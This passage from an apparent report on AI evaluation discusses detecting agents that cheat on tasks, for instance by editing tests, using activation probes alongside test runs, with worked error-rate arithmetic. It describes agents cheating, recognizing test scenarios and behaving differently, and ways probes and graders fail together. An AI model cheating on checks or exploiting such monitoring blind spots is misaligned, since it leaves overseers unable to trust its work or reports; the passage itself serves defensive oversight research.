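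This helps the contextualists' case, because it shows that a record of behavior can be used to predict behavior in new contexts without access to activations. It also gives mechanists something to look for, since a number that predicts 16 kinds of answer may correspond to something in the activations. Smolin and Wilder describe the study of behavior as a counterpart to interpretability, because it specifies exactly what behavior the mechanism has to explain.

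When a model reasoned about the same case several times before giving a probability, about half the variation in its answers came from differences in its line of reasoning. Answers that followed the same reasoning usually predicted each other better than answers that followed different reasoning. The weights therefore fix only part of a model's belief about a case, and the rest develops in the conversation.

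The study covers single decisions, and its hidden number is a belief about one case rather than a trait like honesty. But testers could apply the same method to cheating by estimating an agent's willingness to cheat from 20 of Gray Swan's scenarios and predicting its behavior in the other five. If the predictions succeeded for many such splits, the tracker's average would be a better guide to new tasks. Otherwise, a customer should rely only on the scenarios that resemble its own work.

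### Letting readings choose the tests

Probe readings and tests work better together than either does alone. A detector whose alarms are wrong 91% of the time is a poor basis for accusing an agent of cheating, but it can be very useful for finding contexts worth testing.

Suppose a company has 100,000 past tasks, and its agent would cheat on 100 of them. Testing tasks at random would uncover about one cheat per 1,000 runs. The company could instead apply the detector from the earlier example to the agent's activations as it reads each task, then run only the 1,094 tasks the detector flags. Those runs would uncover 95 cheats, which would take about 95,000 runs to find at random.

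Current probes are not this accurate, but they are better suited to choosing contexts than to monitoring individual runs. In the studies of failure prediction, early activations contained much more information about the task than about a particular attempt at it. Finding tasks on which an agent is likely to cheat requires distinguishing between tasks rather than between attempts.

The developer can then use the test results to evaluate the detector and retrain it. The 1,094 runs give the share of its alarms that were right. To find out how many cheats it missed, the developer also has to test unflagged tasks, which is much harder. If 3,000 of them produce no cheating, the cheating rate could still be as high as 0.1% by the rule of three, or up to 99 missed cheats among the 98,906 unflagged tasks. The developer could not tell whether the detector catches 95% of cheats or only about half.

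The company could still usefully claim that the agent would cheat on fewer than 0.2% of all 100,000 tasks, since the flagged tasks contribute 95 cheats and the others at most about 99. This holds even if the detector is worse than the company thinks, because the claim is based on runs from both groups. But it assumes that the agent treats a rerun like the original task, and that future tasks resemble past ones.

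A developer who needs more examples of missed cheats could plant some, for instance by training a copy of the agent to cheat. But planted tendencies may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own, and the same may be true of the hidden objectives planted for audits.

### Errors in common

Combining a reading with a test is most useful when they fail for different reasons. Suppose the detector raises an alarm and a second check, with the same error rates, also finds cheating. The probability that the agent cheated rises from 9% to 90% if the two checks' errors are independent, but stays at 9% if their errors always coincide.

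A probe result and a test record may well share some mistakes. A language model often labels the examples used to train a probe, and a similar model may grade the tests. If both models label every edited test as cheating, an agent that correctly repaired a faulty test will count as a cheat in both the probe result and the test record. The probe can learn the labeling model's other errors too. People can find some of these errors by checking a sample that includes cases where the probe and the grader agree as well as cases where they disagree. Checking only the disagreements would miss all the errors they share.

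The choice of contexts can also make both a probe result and a test record misleading. If the same team writes the prompts for training the probe and the scenarios for testing the agent, neither will cover a situation nobody on the team thought of. An agent that recognizes the scenarios as tests may behave well and have different activations than it would in real use. In a long conversation, the direction a probe reads may change its meaning, so the probe could miss the contexts that most need testing.

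A developer can make shared errors less likely by testing some tasks chosen at random from real use, regardless of the probe's reading. For some tasks, the developer can also check the outcome without a language model, for example by comparing the test files before and after the agent's work and running hidden tests. These checks don't establish why the agent made an edit, but errors in the probe or the automated grader can't affect them.
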